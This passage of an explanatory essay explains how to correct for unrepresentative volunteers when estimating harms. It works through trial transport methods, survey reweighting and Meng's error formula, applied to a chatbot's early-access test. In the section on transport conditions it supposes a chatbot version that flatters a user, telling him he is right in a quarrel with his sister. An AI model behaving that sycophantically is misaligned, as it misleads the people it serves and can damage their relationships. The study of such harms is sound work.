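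The argument for using unrepresentative volunteers is therefore strongest when a cause affects everyone in much the same way. Tobacco probably damages a volunteer's arteries about as much as anyone else's, and researchers could measure that damage in tens of thousands of UK Biobank smokers. The argument is weaker for people who are both unusual and scarce in the sample. *Associations between multimorbidity and adverse health outcomes* (2022) compared UK Biobank with routine health records and found that UK Biobank's estimates were less reliable for people with many long-term illnesses, because few of them had volunteered.

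The same relative increase in risk can harm more people in one group than in another. Suppose a new chatbot doubles every user's weekly risk of a mental health crisis. Among volunteers whose risk was one in 10,000, it causes one extra crisis a week per 10,000 people. Among users whose risk was already one in 100, it causes 100. A large enough test on the volunteers could measure the doubling correctly and still lead the company to underestimate the harm in the second group by a factor of 100.

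*Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (2025) summarises the argument of Rothman and his co-authors that, when effects differ between people, researchers often learn more from several unrepresentative samples, such as separate age groups, than from one representative sample in which averaging hides an effect on some people. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) defended this position in a reply entitled *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*. A perfectly representative group of 5,000 chatbot users would indeed be of little help, since only three or four would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But their argument supports deliberately recruiting enough people from each group of interest, and doesn't justify a company relying on whoever happens to sign up.

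### Whether people with mental illness take part

Norway's HUNT study has invited every adult in the county of Nord-Trøndelag to a series of health surveys. After the third survey (2006–08), Langhammer, Krokstad and colleagues sent non-participants a short questionnaire, and nearly 7,000 returned it (*The HUNT study*, 2012). Of the women who returned it, 12.1% reported mental distress, compared with 7.9% of women who had taken part in the main survey. For men, the figures were 9.4% and 6.3%. Over the following two years, non-participants died at 2.8 times the rate of participants of the same age.

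The gap in distress is smaller than it may look. If the women who returned the short questionnaire were typical of all those who had stayed away, about 48% of distressed women took part in the main survey, compared with 60% of other women. The true gap is probably larger, since the most distressed may have ignored both questionnaires, but distressed women still took part at well over a quarter of the usual rate.

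For psychosis, a quarter is more plausible. *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey* (Knudsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish study in which psychotic disorders were three times as common among people who declined a health survey as among those who took part. If only a small share of users joined a programme, the same gap would mean that people with psychotic disorders joined at about a third of the average rate.

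People at genetic risk of schizophrenia also seem more likely to drop out of studies, even if they are not ill. In *Association of Genetic Risk for Schizophrenia With Nonparticipation Over Time*, Martin, Tilling and colleagues (2016) calculated a genetic risk score for 7,867 children in ALSPAC, most of whom would never develop schizophrenia. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of missing a clinic visit between the ages of 7 and 15 rose by 14–16%. The effect is modest, and the score explained less than 0.5% of the variation in attendance. But the effect hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the mother's education, the family's social position, home ownership and the child's behaviour, so weights based on these traits would have done little to correct it.

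Taylor and colleagues found that ALSPAC families with a higher genetic risk of depression or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also took part less. They found no consistent pattern for bipolar disorder or autism.

Knudsen's own study found the opposite for some conditions. The researchers invited 16,599 people who had answered the fourth HUNT survey to an interview about mental health, and 4,220 agreed. Specialist mental health services had given outpatient treatment to 20.8% of participants, compared with 16.9% of non-participants. People with depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and ADHD were all more likely to take part. There was no clear difference for psychotic disorders, but only ten participants had such a diagnosis from a specialist.

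The researchers suggested that people with experience of mental illness found the subject more relevant or wanted a chance to talk. Everyone invited had already answered one long survey, which would have excluded many of those too unwell to take part. Motives also mattered in the third HUNT survey, where about 55% of the women who took part had long-lasting muscle or joint pain, compared with 42% of those who returned the short questionnaire. Langhammer and colleagues thought people with a troublesome complaint might hope to benefit from an examination, while those with a serious disease were already seeing a doctor.

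An early-access programme for a chatbot offers a different benefit, a newer version of something people already use. It could attract heavy users who are attached to the chatbot, just as the Norwegian interview attracted people interested in mental health. The surveys of software testers at Mozilla and ESET don't show whether this happens, because they didn't cover attachment or distress. People with the same illness might even respond in opposite ways, since someone who believes that ChatGPT is revealing secret truths may be eager to try the next version, while someone who believes that OpenAI is spying on them will not sign up.

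A company therefore can't assume its volunteers are more or less vulnerable than other users. Before the test begins, it could compare how much the two groups had been using the chatbot, and how often late at night. This would give part of the answer, but it wouldn't show whether anyone with psychosis had joined.

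## Carrying the result of an HIV drug trial over to all patients

Van Alten and colleagues used weights to describe the people whom UK Biobank had invited. A company testing a chatbot needs to estimate an effect, the harm a new version would add if all its users had it. Medical researchers have the same problem after a drug trial, when they know how the drug affected the participants and want to estimate how it would affect other patients. Statisticians call this transporting the effect. Transportability is the question of whether the available data allow it and, if so, by what formula.

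The HIV drug trial ACTG 320 has become a standard example of carrying a trial result over to all patients. It enrolled 1,156 people in the United States between January 1996 and January 1997. Everyone took two older drugs, and Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned about half to take indinavir as well and the rest to take a placebo. The participants were not typical of Americans with HIV. According to the Treatment Action Group, an HIV research and advocacy organisation, 83% were men. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* reports that several trials by the same research network had too few Black and Hispanic women and too few people over 40.

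Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing evidence from randomized clinical trials to target populations*, estimated what the trial would have found in people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006, adjusting for age, sex and race. They used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate each participant's chance of being in the trial, and weighted the participants accordingly. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* outlines this method, which resembles the one van Alten and colleagues later used for UK Biobank.

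In the trial, people who took indinavir developed AIDS or died at 0.51 times the rate of those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.33 to 0.77. After weighting, the estimate was 0.57, with an interval of 0.33 to 1.00. The drug still seemed to work, though slightly less well. But the interval was much wider, and its upper end reached 1.00, which would mean no benefit.

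The weighted estimate is also reliable only if age, sex and race are the only differences between trial patients and all patients that affect the result. According to the AIDS Clinical Trials Group's *AIDS-Placebo Clinical Trials Group Study 320 Data*, patients could enter the trial only if they had taken zidovudine, an older HIV drug, for at least three months and had no more than 200 CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, per cubic millimetre of blood. Many people with HIV have more CD4 cells than that. If the benefit of indinavir depends on the CD4 count, giving extra weight to a young woman with 80 cells does not show what the drug would do for a young woman with 500.

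### Deriving the transport formula

Suppose researchers divide people into strata, such as women in their thirties, and label each stratum *z*. They want to know what the average outcome in the target population would be if everyone in it took the drug, and they can calculate this in three steps.

1. By simple arithmetic, this average equals the average outcome in each stratum multiplied by that stratum's share of the target population, added up over all the strata.
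2. Nobody has observed those outcomes, because the people in the target population have not all taken the drug. The researchers substitute the average outcome that trial participants in the same stratum would have had on the drug.
3. Only some of those participants took the drug, but random assignment makes them comparable to the others in their stratum. Their observed average can therefore stand in for the whole stratum.

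The researchers do the same for the comparison treatment and subtract one result from the other. This gives the transport formula:

effect in the target population = Σ (effect among participants in stratum *z*) × (share of the target population in stratum *z*),

where Σ means adding up over all the strata.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out five conditions for carrying a trial's result over to another population. Two concern the comparison inside the trial, and random assignment satisfies both. The other three can fail however well the researchers run the trial.

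The second step assumes that participants and other people in the same stratum would respond alike on average, and this assumption is the hardest to check. It fails if researchers have missed a trait that both changes the effect (an effect modifier) and is more common in one group than in the other. If lonely people react worse to a chatbot but are as common among the testers as among all users, leaving out loneliness does not bias the average. Leaving out age is also harmless if testers are younger than other users but age makes no difference to the effect. Dahabreh and colleagues called the assumption strong and said that no test on the data can confirm it.

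The formula also requires positivity, meaning that every stratum must include trial participants, because otherwise there is no effect to enter for that stratum. Missing strata are a common problem in medicine. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites an estimate that trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one large American study.

Finally, the treatment and the outcome have to mean the same thing in both groups. Li, Buchanan and Cole, who later reanalysed ACTG 320, give the example of a trial whose participants receive counselling to help them take their pills, while ordinary patients receive none. Conditions can also change after a trial, as they did for spironolactone, a heart drug whose harms grew once doctors prescribed it more widely. A chatbot test differs from ordinary use in a similar way when the tester has a new account with no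 stored memories.

One person's outcome must also not depend on which version other people have. This condition could easily fail for sycophancy. In an early-access test, the flattering new version of a chatbot may tell a volunteer that he is right in a quarrel with his sister, while her older version suggests that she apologise. After release, both would have the flattering version.

### Ten thousand testers, 200 of them isolated

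Suppose a company recruits 10,000 testers and randomly assigns half of them to the old version of its chatbot and half to the new one. Some users are isolated and use the chatbot heavily. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of user | Share of testers | Share of all users | Harmed by old version | Harmed by new version | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated heavy users | 2% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
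| Everyone else | 98% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The new version harms an additional 0.198% of testers (0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%). It would harm an additional 0.59% of all users (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.1%), about three times the share for testers.

The company can get the right average for all users by weighting each tester by their stratum's share of all users divided by its share of testers. Each isolated tester then counts 5 times (10% divided by 2%) and each of the others 0.918 times (90% divided by 98%). This is another form of the transport formula. If positivity fails because a stratum has no testers, the company can't calculate that stratum's weight, since it would have to divide by zero.

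In practice there may be dozens of traits, and some combinations of them will have only a few testers. Researchers therefore usually model each person's probability of taking part, as Cole and Stuart did, and weight each participant by the inverse of that probability. If this company has a million users, 100,000 of them are isolated heavy users, and 200 of those joined, or one in 500. Of the other 900,000 users, 9,800 joined, or about one in 92. The weights are therefore 500 and about 92, which are in the same proportion as 5 and 0.918.

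These are inverse-probability weights, and they make the testers resemble all users, including themselves. Inverse-odds weights make them resemble only the users who did not take part. With inverse-odds weights, each of the 200 isolated testers stands for 499 of the 99,800 isolated users outside the test, and each of the other testers stands for about 91 of the other users outside it. The two methods give almost the same answer here because so few users joined. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) argues that researchers more often want the effect in everyone, but that inverse-odds weights may suit a pilot study meant to decide whether to extend a programme to the people left out. A company deciding whether to release a model after a small test is in much the same position.

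Weighting gives the right answer on average, but the result of any one test would depend on just 200 isolated testers, 100 with each version. The company should expect about seven cases of harm among those with the new version and two among those with the old one. If by chance it saw five and three instead, its estimate of the added harm would fall from 5% to 2% for isolated users, and from 0.59% to about 0.29% for all users.

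With the rates in the table, the 95% interval around the weighted estimate would run from roughly zero to 1.2%. The interval around the uncorrected average of 0.198% would be much narrower, from 0.01% to 0.39%, but would exclude the true rate, so a company that chose between the estimates on precision alone would pick the wrong one.

### Why the effective sample size can mislead

By the formula used for UK Biobank's volunteers, the company's 10,000 testers have an effective sample size of about 7,500. The formula understates the loss in this example because it uses only the weights and ignores where the harm occurs. The testers with the largest weights also have the most variable outcomes, because nearly all the added harm falls on people like them.

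A fairer comparison is with a random sample of the company's users. About 2,500 randomly chosen users would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one, so the company has effectively lost three quarters of its sample, not one quarter. Along with the effective sample size, it should report the interval around its estimate of the harm and the number of isolated people that estimate is based on.

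The company would do better to recruit more isolated people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 testers were isolated heavy users, the interval would narrow to between 0.3% and 0.9%. That would be enough to show that the new version does some harm, but not precisely how much.

### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Instead of weighting the testers, a company could use their results to build a model that predicts harm under each version based on a person's traits. It would then apply the model to its users' traits and average the predictions for each version. This method, called outcome modelling, can be more precise than weighting. It can also hide a lack of data, because the model will produce a prediction even for a kind of person who was not among the testers.

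Doubly robust methods combine the two. They begin with the outcome model's predictions for the target population, measure how wrong the model was for the people in the test, and add a weighted average of those errors. Suppose the company's model ignores isolation and predicts that the new version adds 0.198% to everyone's risk. That is 4.802 points too low for isolated testers and 0.098 points too high for the others. Weighted by the groups' shares of all users, the errors come to

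0.10 × 4.802 − 0.90 × 0.098 = 0.392.

Adding this to 0.198% gives 0.59%, which is the right answer even though the outcome model is wrong. The estimate is also right if the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, because the model's errors still average out to zero. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

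Li, Buchanan and Cole applied all three methods to ACTG 320 in *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021). They looked at how much patients' CD4 counts rose in the first four weeks, and adjusted for sex, race, age, initial CD4 count and any history of injecting drugs. They estimated how common these traits were in the target population from two long-running studies of people with HIV, one of them restricted to women. The table shows how many more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre patients gained with indinavir than without it, with 95% intervals in brackets.

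| Method | All people with HIV | Women with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| None (trial participants only) | 19 (12 to 25) | 24 (7 to 41) |
| Weighting | 18 (10 to 25) | 39 (17 to 61) |
| Outcome model | 14 (5 to 23) | 25 (−6 to 55) |
| Doubly robust | 15 (6 to 24) | between 25 and 39 (−3 to 60) |

The methods agree that the benefit carries over to the whole population, but for women they disagree on its size and on whether the data clearly show a benefit. The trial included only about 200 women, as few as the isolated testers in the invented example. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that when a trial shrank from 1,000 participants to 200, weighting could become very imprecise and its 95% intervals missed the true value too often. The doubly robust estimates were more reliable. The size of the trial mattered more than the size of the sample from the target population, because only the trial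 contains outcomes.

The other example, a trial comparing two pairs of HIV drugs, was less reassuring. The estimated difference between the treatments was six cells among the participants, but most of the methods gave a slightly negative difference for the whole population. For women, two versions of weighting gave differences of 52 and 24 cells, while the outcome model and the doubly robust methods gave negative estimates in the researchers' preferred analysis. All the intervals included zero, so it remained unclear whether either pair worked better for women.

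Comparing the methods can reveal a mistake. When the doubly robust estimate is close to the outcome model's and far from the weighted one, as it was for women in this second trial, the model of who takes part is probably wrong. If it is closer to the weighted estimate, the outcome model is more likely to be wrong. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that outcome models and doubly robust methods are often more precise than weighting when researchers specify them correctly. A company could run all three with little extra work, and should worry if the results disagree.

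The weighting should also account for people who drop out. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* carried over the results of a large trial in Zambia and South Africa, multiplying each participant's inverse-odds weight by a second weight that accounted for the chance of dropping out. The same adjustment would help with the MIT trial, which most participants did not finish. But these weights depend on what the researchers know about the people who leave, so they cannot account for a breakdown that could not have been predicted from the records.

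### When isolated volunteers are hardier than other isolated people

Now suppose that the isolated people who volunteer for the company's test are doing fairly well. They have the energy to fill in forms and are curious about new technology. The new version adds harm to only 1% of them, but still to 5% of all isolated users. Weighting now gives an estimate of 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.1%, or 0.19%, while the true figure is still 0.59%.

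The company could not tell from its weights that its figure was wrong. Counting each isolated tester five times would make the testers match its users exactly on isolation, but they would still differ on hardiness, which the company had not measured. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would only make the company more confident in that figure.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed selection diagrams to make such assumptions explicit. Researchers first draw arrows from causes to effects, such as from chatbot version and isolation to harm. They then add a square and draw an arrow from it to every variable that might work differently in the two populations. If the square points only to isolation, the populations differ in their share of isolated people, and the transport formula corrects for this. If it also points to harm, people with the same recorded traits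 may respond differently, and reweighting by isolation is no longer enough. Leaving out an arrow is therefore an assumption that someone at the company should be able to defend.

The diagrams also show why adjusting for a stand-in is risky. Pearl and Bareinboim imagined carrying a result from Los Angeles to New York when age changes a treatment's effect but researchers have recorded only how well people speak a language. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result already applies, and adjusting for language would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, researchers may need to adjust. The language data look the same in both cases, so researchers need other knowledge to tell which case they face.

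The Institute of Medicine's workshop report *Observational Studies in a Learning Health System* (2013) gives a real example. The cardiologist Robert Califf described a worldwide trial in which the blood thinner ticagrelor did better than an older drug in every group the researchers had defined in advance, except patients in North America. Further analysis suggested that this was because North Americans took more aspirin. A doctor who considered only the continent would expect ticagrelor to have no advantage for a patient in Toronto, even one who took very little aspirin.

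Hours of use can be a poor stand-in for isolation, though an AI company would be tempted to use them because it already records them. Suppose one in five heavy users among the testers is isolated, because many of the others are programmers, while half of all heavy users are isolated. With the rates in the example, the new version would harm about an additional 1.1% of heavy users among the testers and 2.6% of heavy users in general. Weighting the testers by hours of use would not correct this difference.

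For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that always determines whether a formula exists and, if it does, returns it. The procedure takes the diagram as given, so if hardy people are more likely to volunteer, researchers have to include that in the diagram themselves.

### Testing how much the answer depends on an assumption

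The company could still use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong its estimate would be if its volunteers were unusually hardy. It would keep the 1% it measured among isolated testers and recalculate the estimate using several guesses at the rate among isolated users outside the test.

| Harm to isolated users, compared with isolated testers | Isolated users harmed | All users harmed |
|---|---|---|
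| The same | 1% | 0.19% |
| Twice as common | 2% | 0.29% |
| Five times as common | 5% | 0.59% |
| Ten times as common | 10% | 1.09% |

If the company has decided not to release a version that adds harm to more than 0.5% of users, the table shows that its decision depends on whether isolated users are more than about four times as vulnerable as isolated testers. The table does not show which row is right, but psychiatrists might have a useful opinion about whether the difference is that large. Asking them this is better than asking whether the volunteers are "representative".

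The same approach helps when the company knows which testers are isolated but not which users are. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* gives methods for this situation, which is common because trials usually record more about their participants than anyone knows about the population. Suppose the testers answered a questionnaire about loneliness and, as in the original example, the new version added harm to 5% of the isolated ones. It would add harm to about 0.35% of all users if 5% of them are isolated, and to 1.08% if 20% are.

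The company could also use the old version, which all its other users still have, to check whether its volunteers are typical. Dahabreh and colleagues note that outcomes from the target population, when researchers have them, can help to evaluate the assumptions. If the old version harms a far smaller share of isolated testers than of isolated users in general, the volunteers are probably hardier. The statistician Eloise Kaizar described a similar comparison to the Institute of Medicine workshop. Trials had suggested that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts or behaviour among adolescents. A larger share of people take antidepressants in such trials than in the general population, so she and her colleagues expected suicidal thoughts or behaviour to be more common in the trials. They were not, so the researchers concluded that they could not treat the participants as a random sample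 of adolescents.

This check would be weak, though, with only 100 isolated testers on the old version. If they had the same 2% risk as other isolated users, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no cases among them, so seeing none would not show that they were hardier. And even if the two groups did have the same risk with the old version, they might react differently to the new one.

### Minors and other people whom the test excludes

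If the company admits only adults, it has no results from minors to weight. It might give extra weight to its 18-year-old testers, but that would assume children react like 18-year-olds, and nothing in the test supports that assumption.

According to Dahabreh and colleagues, whether researchers can carry a trial's result over to people who were not eligible for it depends on why those people were ineligible. If a trial recruited only in certain cities, and where people live makes no difference to their outcomes once the researchers have allowed for other traits, they can ignore location when they carry the result over. A company that tested its chatbot only in Canada might make that argument about the United States. It would be much harder to argue that age makes no difference to how a person responds to flattery or affection.

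Kaizar called it extrapolation to apply a trial's result to anyone the trial could not have included, and said that trials commonly exclude at least half of the target population. In one diabetes trial she described, insulin pumps controlled blood sugar better than injections did, but the trial had excluded patients who did not check their blood sugar regularly. Those patients were the most likely to benefit from a pump, so the trial probably underestimated the average benefit. A chatbot test that excludes minors or distressed people could similarly underestimate the average harm.

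One option is to report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Suppose that 0.59% is correct for adults, that minors make up 5% of users, and that the new version does not protect any minors from harm. If it harms no minors, it adds harm to 0.95 × 0.59%, or 0.56%, of all users. If it harms every minor, the total is 5.56%. The gap between the bounds equals the minors' share of users, so recruiting more adults would not narrow it.

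Bounds this wide rarely help much with a decision, but the company can narrow them by making an explicit assumption. If it assumes that minors are at most twice as vulnerable as isolated adults, the new version adds harm to at most 10% of minors and to about 1.06% of all users. Anyone who finds the assumption too optimistic can substitute their own figure.

Kaizar suggested working backwards to find how large the effect on the excluded people would have to be to change the conclusion. If the company's limit were additional harm to 1% of all users, the new version could harm almost an additional 9% of minors before the average reached that limit. This is a good reason not to rely on the average, though a similar result might be reassuring for a drug with a modest benefit. A chatbot that harmed one child in 12 would be unacceptable whatever its effect on everyone else. The company should report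 that it has no estimate for minors.

Data from elsewhere might fill some of the gap. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes methods that combine a randomised trial with ordinary records of how people in the target population fared. The records may cover people the trial left out, and the trial may help correct the records for the lack of random assignment. The company has no such records for a model it hasn't released, so it would have to rely on how minors fared with earlier versions and assume that the new one resembles them.

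### What a company would have to know about its users

All of this requires a comparison group. If the company gave the new version to all 10,000 testers, it could weight the results and estimate that 0.88% of its users would come to harm. But it could not estimate how much of that harm the new version caused, because it would not know that 0.29% would have come to harm anyway with the old version. Users who stayed on the old version could not serve as the comparison group, because they did not volunteer. An opt-in phase therefore needs to assign volunteers at random to the new or old version, and some will be disappointed to receive the old one.

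The company also has to measure the same traits in its testers and its users. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* advises people who run trials to record anything that might change a treatment's effect, because they cannot easily collect it later. Testers can answer questions about loneliness, sleep and past illness when they sign up, but most users have never answered such questions.

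The company could try to infer these traits from conversations, much as Phang and colleagues searched ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues. This would cover everybody, including people who would ignore a survey. But it would require analysing what people wrote in confidence to guess whether they were lonely or ill, and a list of these guesses could do great damage if it leaked or if the company used it to sell things. If the company gave its testers a questionnaire but inferred its users' isolation from their conversations, it might also be comparing two different things.

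The transport formula uses only the share of users in each stratum, so nobody needs a list of which users are isolated. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* lists methods that work with summary figures from the target population, and Li and colleagues did not need to match the people in their trial to the people in their population studies. An anonymous survey of a few thousand randomly chosen users might be enough, as long as isolated people were as likely to answer it as everyone else.

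## Two large opt-in surveys, one corrected by reweighting and one not

Pollsters can sometimes check whether reweighting worked by comparing their estimates with an election result or official count. This was possible for two very large online surveys. In 2012, an American election poll on the Xbox games console attracted respondents who were very unlike the electorate, but its adjusted estimate came within a percentage point of the result. In 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey of Facebook users overestimated the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, although its organisers had also weighted the answers.

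| | Xbox poll | Delphi-Facebook survey |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 345,858 people, 750,148 interviews | About 250,000 responses a week |
| How people joined | They found the poll on their console | They accepted an invitation on Facebook |
| Traits used in the adjustment | Sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology, past vote | Age, sex, state and some attributes known to Facebook |
| Benchmark | Election result | Official count of first doses |
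| Error after adjustment | 0.6 points | 17 points |

### From Xbox players to the electorate

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* describes the Xbox poll, which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues ran for the last 45 days of the race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a Romney landslide, but Obama won with 52% of the votes cast for the two candidates.

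The same thing had happened to the magazine *Literary Digest* in 1936. It received more than two million replies to a postal poll, mostly from its own subscribers and from people who owned cars or telephones. It predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Landon won only two states.

Wang and colleagues corrected their sample with a method called multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which has four steps.

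1. They divided the electorate into cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election. This gave 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents, so many cells must have been empty.
2. Because averages within such small cells would be useless, they fitted a regression model that predicted people's votes from their traits. Each category, such as being over 65 or living in Ohio, moved the prediction up or down by some amount. The model is "multilevel" because it also estimates how much the categories of a trait usually differ, and pulls the estimate for any category with little data towards the average.
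3. They used the model to predict support for Obama in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. They multiplied each cell's prediction, *ŷ*, by the number of voters in that cell, *N*, and divided the total by the number of all voters: estimate = Σ *Nŷ* / Σ *N*.

The fourth step is poststratification, which applies the transport formula to people's answers instead of treatment effects. The researchers took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so they could have made the same calculation before the 2012 election.

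The model can estimate support among older women, who seldom play on an Xbox, because it also uses data from older men and younger women. It put Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Its estimates differed most from the exit poll for small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which neither source was very reliable.

Learning about one group from others would be riskier in a chatbot test. In the Xbox model, being a woman and being over 65 each shifted a person's predicted vote by a fixed amount, whatever their other traits. Suppose isolation and late-night use each double the odds of harm from a chatbot. A model of this kind would predict that together they quadruple the odds. If they actually multiply the odds by 20, the model will underestimate the harm to isolated people who use the chatbot late at night. The company could add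 a term for the combination, but it would need enough such testers to estimate it.

### A random invitation that 1% accepted

The Delphi-Facebook survey looked more scientific than the Xbox poll because each day Facebook invited a random sample of its active users to answer questions from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the survey's estimates with the count of first doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the third week of March 2021, the survey estimated that 46% of adults had received a dose, while the CDC's figure was 35%. By mid-May the gap had grown to 17 percentage points.

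Facebook invited a random sample of its active users to the survey, but about 1% of them took part, so the respondents were still largely self-selected. An AI company that invited randomly chosen users to join an early-access group would have the same problem if most of them ignored the invitation.

The organisers weighted the responses by age, sex and state, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the sample, compared with 39% of American adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so underrepresenting them raised the estimate. But based on the survey's own figures for each level of education, correcting this would have lowered the late-March estimate by only about four points, and the error was more than ten.

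Education and race were not the whole problem. Another large survey, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, weighted for both and received about 75,000 responses each time, yet it overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may also have had the wrong mix of political views or too few people from rural areas. People who trust official institutions may be more willing both to answer a health survey and to accept a vaccine. Neither survey recorded political party, so nobody could weight the answers by it.

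A much smaller poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 respondents each time, did better and was 4.2 points too high in May. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses, lends tablets to people without internet access, and gets answers from about half of those it invites. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of the March polls using only age and sex, its error grew by just one point. The poll's accuracy therefore came much more from who took part than from the weights.

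Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample didn't guarantee accuracy. The problem appeared outside the United States too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18–59 and found that 24 clearly overestimated the rate and five clearly underestimated it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey about a tenth of its size.

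### What past vote contributed

The Xbox researchers had a great advantage because most people vote for the same party from one election to the next. Suppose an electorate split evenly between Democrats and Republicans last time, and 95% of each side will vote the same way again, so support for the Democrat is 50%. If 70% of a poll's respondents voted Republican last time, the raw result will be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%, or 32%. Weighting by past vote brings it back to 50%. Weighting by age may do nothing if Republicans are equally overrepresented in every age group.

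The researchers had measured the traits that influenced both who joined and how they voted, and exit polls showed how common each combination of traits was among voters. Having this information seems to have mattered more than the sophistication of MRP. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, a later account of the same poll by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports that a simpler method called raking also corrected much of the bias. Raking adjusts the weights until the total for each trait matches the population's. Like MRP, it used party and past vote, though it somewhat overestimated Obama's support.

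Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the Xbox answers for party affiliation. They found that much of the apparent movement in the polls during the campaign came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, and that few people had changed their minds. A company that tracks its testers' ratings from week to week could also mistake a change in who answers for a change in opinion, because the average will rise if unhappy testers stop answering.

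The Xbox result is still only one success. Wang and colleagues published it after the election, when they knew the outcome, and a different model might have done worse. But the result does show that a very lopsided sample can be good enough if the researchers have measured the right things.

### A chatbot user's equivalent of past vote

Past vote was almost the same measure as the outcome, taken four years earlier. In a chatbot test, the nearest equivalent would be how each user was doing before they joined. A company could look at how many hours people had spent using the chatbot, how often they used it late at night, and whether their earlier conversations showed signs of distress.

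It almost certainly has the first two. OpenAI identified its heaviest voice-mode users for a survey, so it could compare testers with all its users on exactly the same measure, which is better than comparing a poll with an exit poll. But hours of use are as weak an indicator of vulnerability as of isolation, and late-night use may not be much better.

Earlier distress is a closer equivalent to past vote. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has no ready-made record of it for every user. But it could run the detectors behind its weekly estimates of psychosis, suicidal intent and emotional attachment on the testers' conversations from the months before they joined, and on conversations from a random sample of other users.

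Such a measure would miss people who had only just started using the chatbot and people who had never confided in it. It would also go out of date quickly, because distress can begin in an afternoon. Gelman and colleagues defended weighting by party partly because party allegiance changes more slowly than voting intentions. Even a good record of past distress would mainly predict who is likely to be distressed again, which is not quite the same as who will react badly to a new version.

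The Facebook survey suggests that even a company that knows a great deal about its users may not have enough data to correct a survey by reweighting. In the first stage of weighting, Facebook used age, sex and other attributes it had found to be related to people's survey answers, but the estimate was still 17 points too high.

If a company does try this with a chatbot, it should measure testers' distress before anyone receives the new version, since the new version might change it. The Xbox poll used a similar safeguard. Respondents gave their party and past vote only once, before their first poll, so a new Obama supporter could not later start calling himself a Democrat and distort the adjustment.

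### How a tiny correlation can hide most of a harm

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average. Suppose *R* is 1 for each user who joins a test and 0 for everyone else, and *X* is 1 for each user who suffers the harm and 0 for everyone else. Let *f* be the share of all users who join. Then

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

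where *ρ* is the correlation between *R* and *X* among all users, and *σ* is the standard deviation of *X*, which measures how much users differ. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is negative if harmed people are less likely to join.

The formula follows from simple algebra. The average among the testers differs from the average among all users by the covariance of *R* and *X*, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term. The algebra does not require a random sample, so the formula holds for any group.

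Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 10,000 of them join a test, and a harm affects 0.15% of all users. One user in 120,000 joins, so the middle term is about 346. The standard deviation is √(0.0015 × 0.9985), or 0.0387. Multiplying the two makes the error 13.4 times the correlation.

A representative group of 10,000 would include 15 affected people. A test that missed three quarters of them would underestimate the rate by 0.1125 percentage points. This would take a correlation of −0.001125/13.4, or about −0.00008, which is too small for anyone to notice in a table of correlations.

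Even with a correlation this small, affected people would be joining at a quarter of the average rate. The correlation is small because joining and the harm are both so rare, which limits how large it can be. If the correlation were about −0.00011, the group would contain no affected people at all. A company should therefore look at how often different kinds of people join, and not be reassured by a correlation close to zero.

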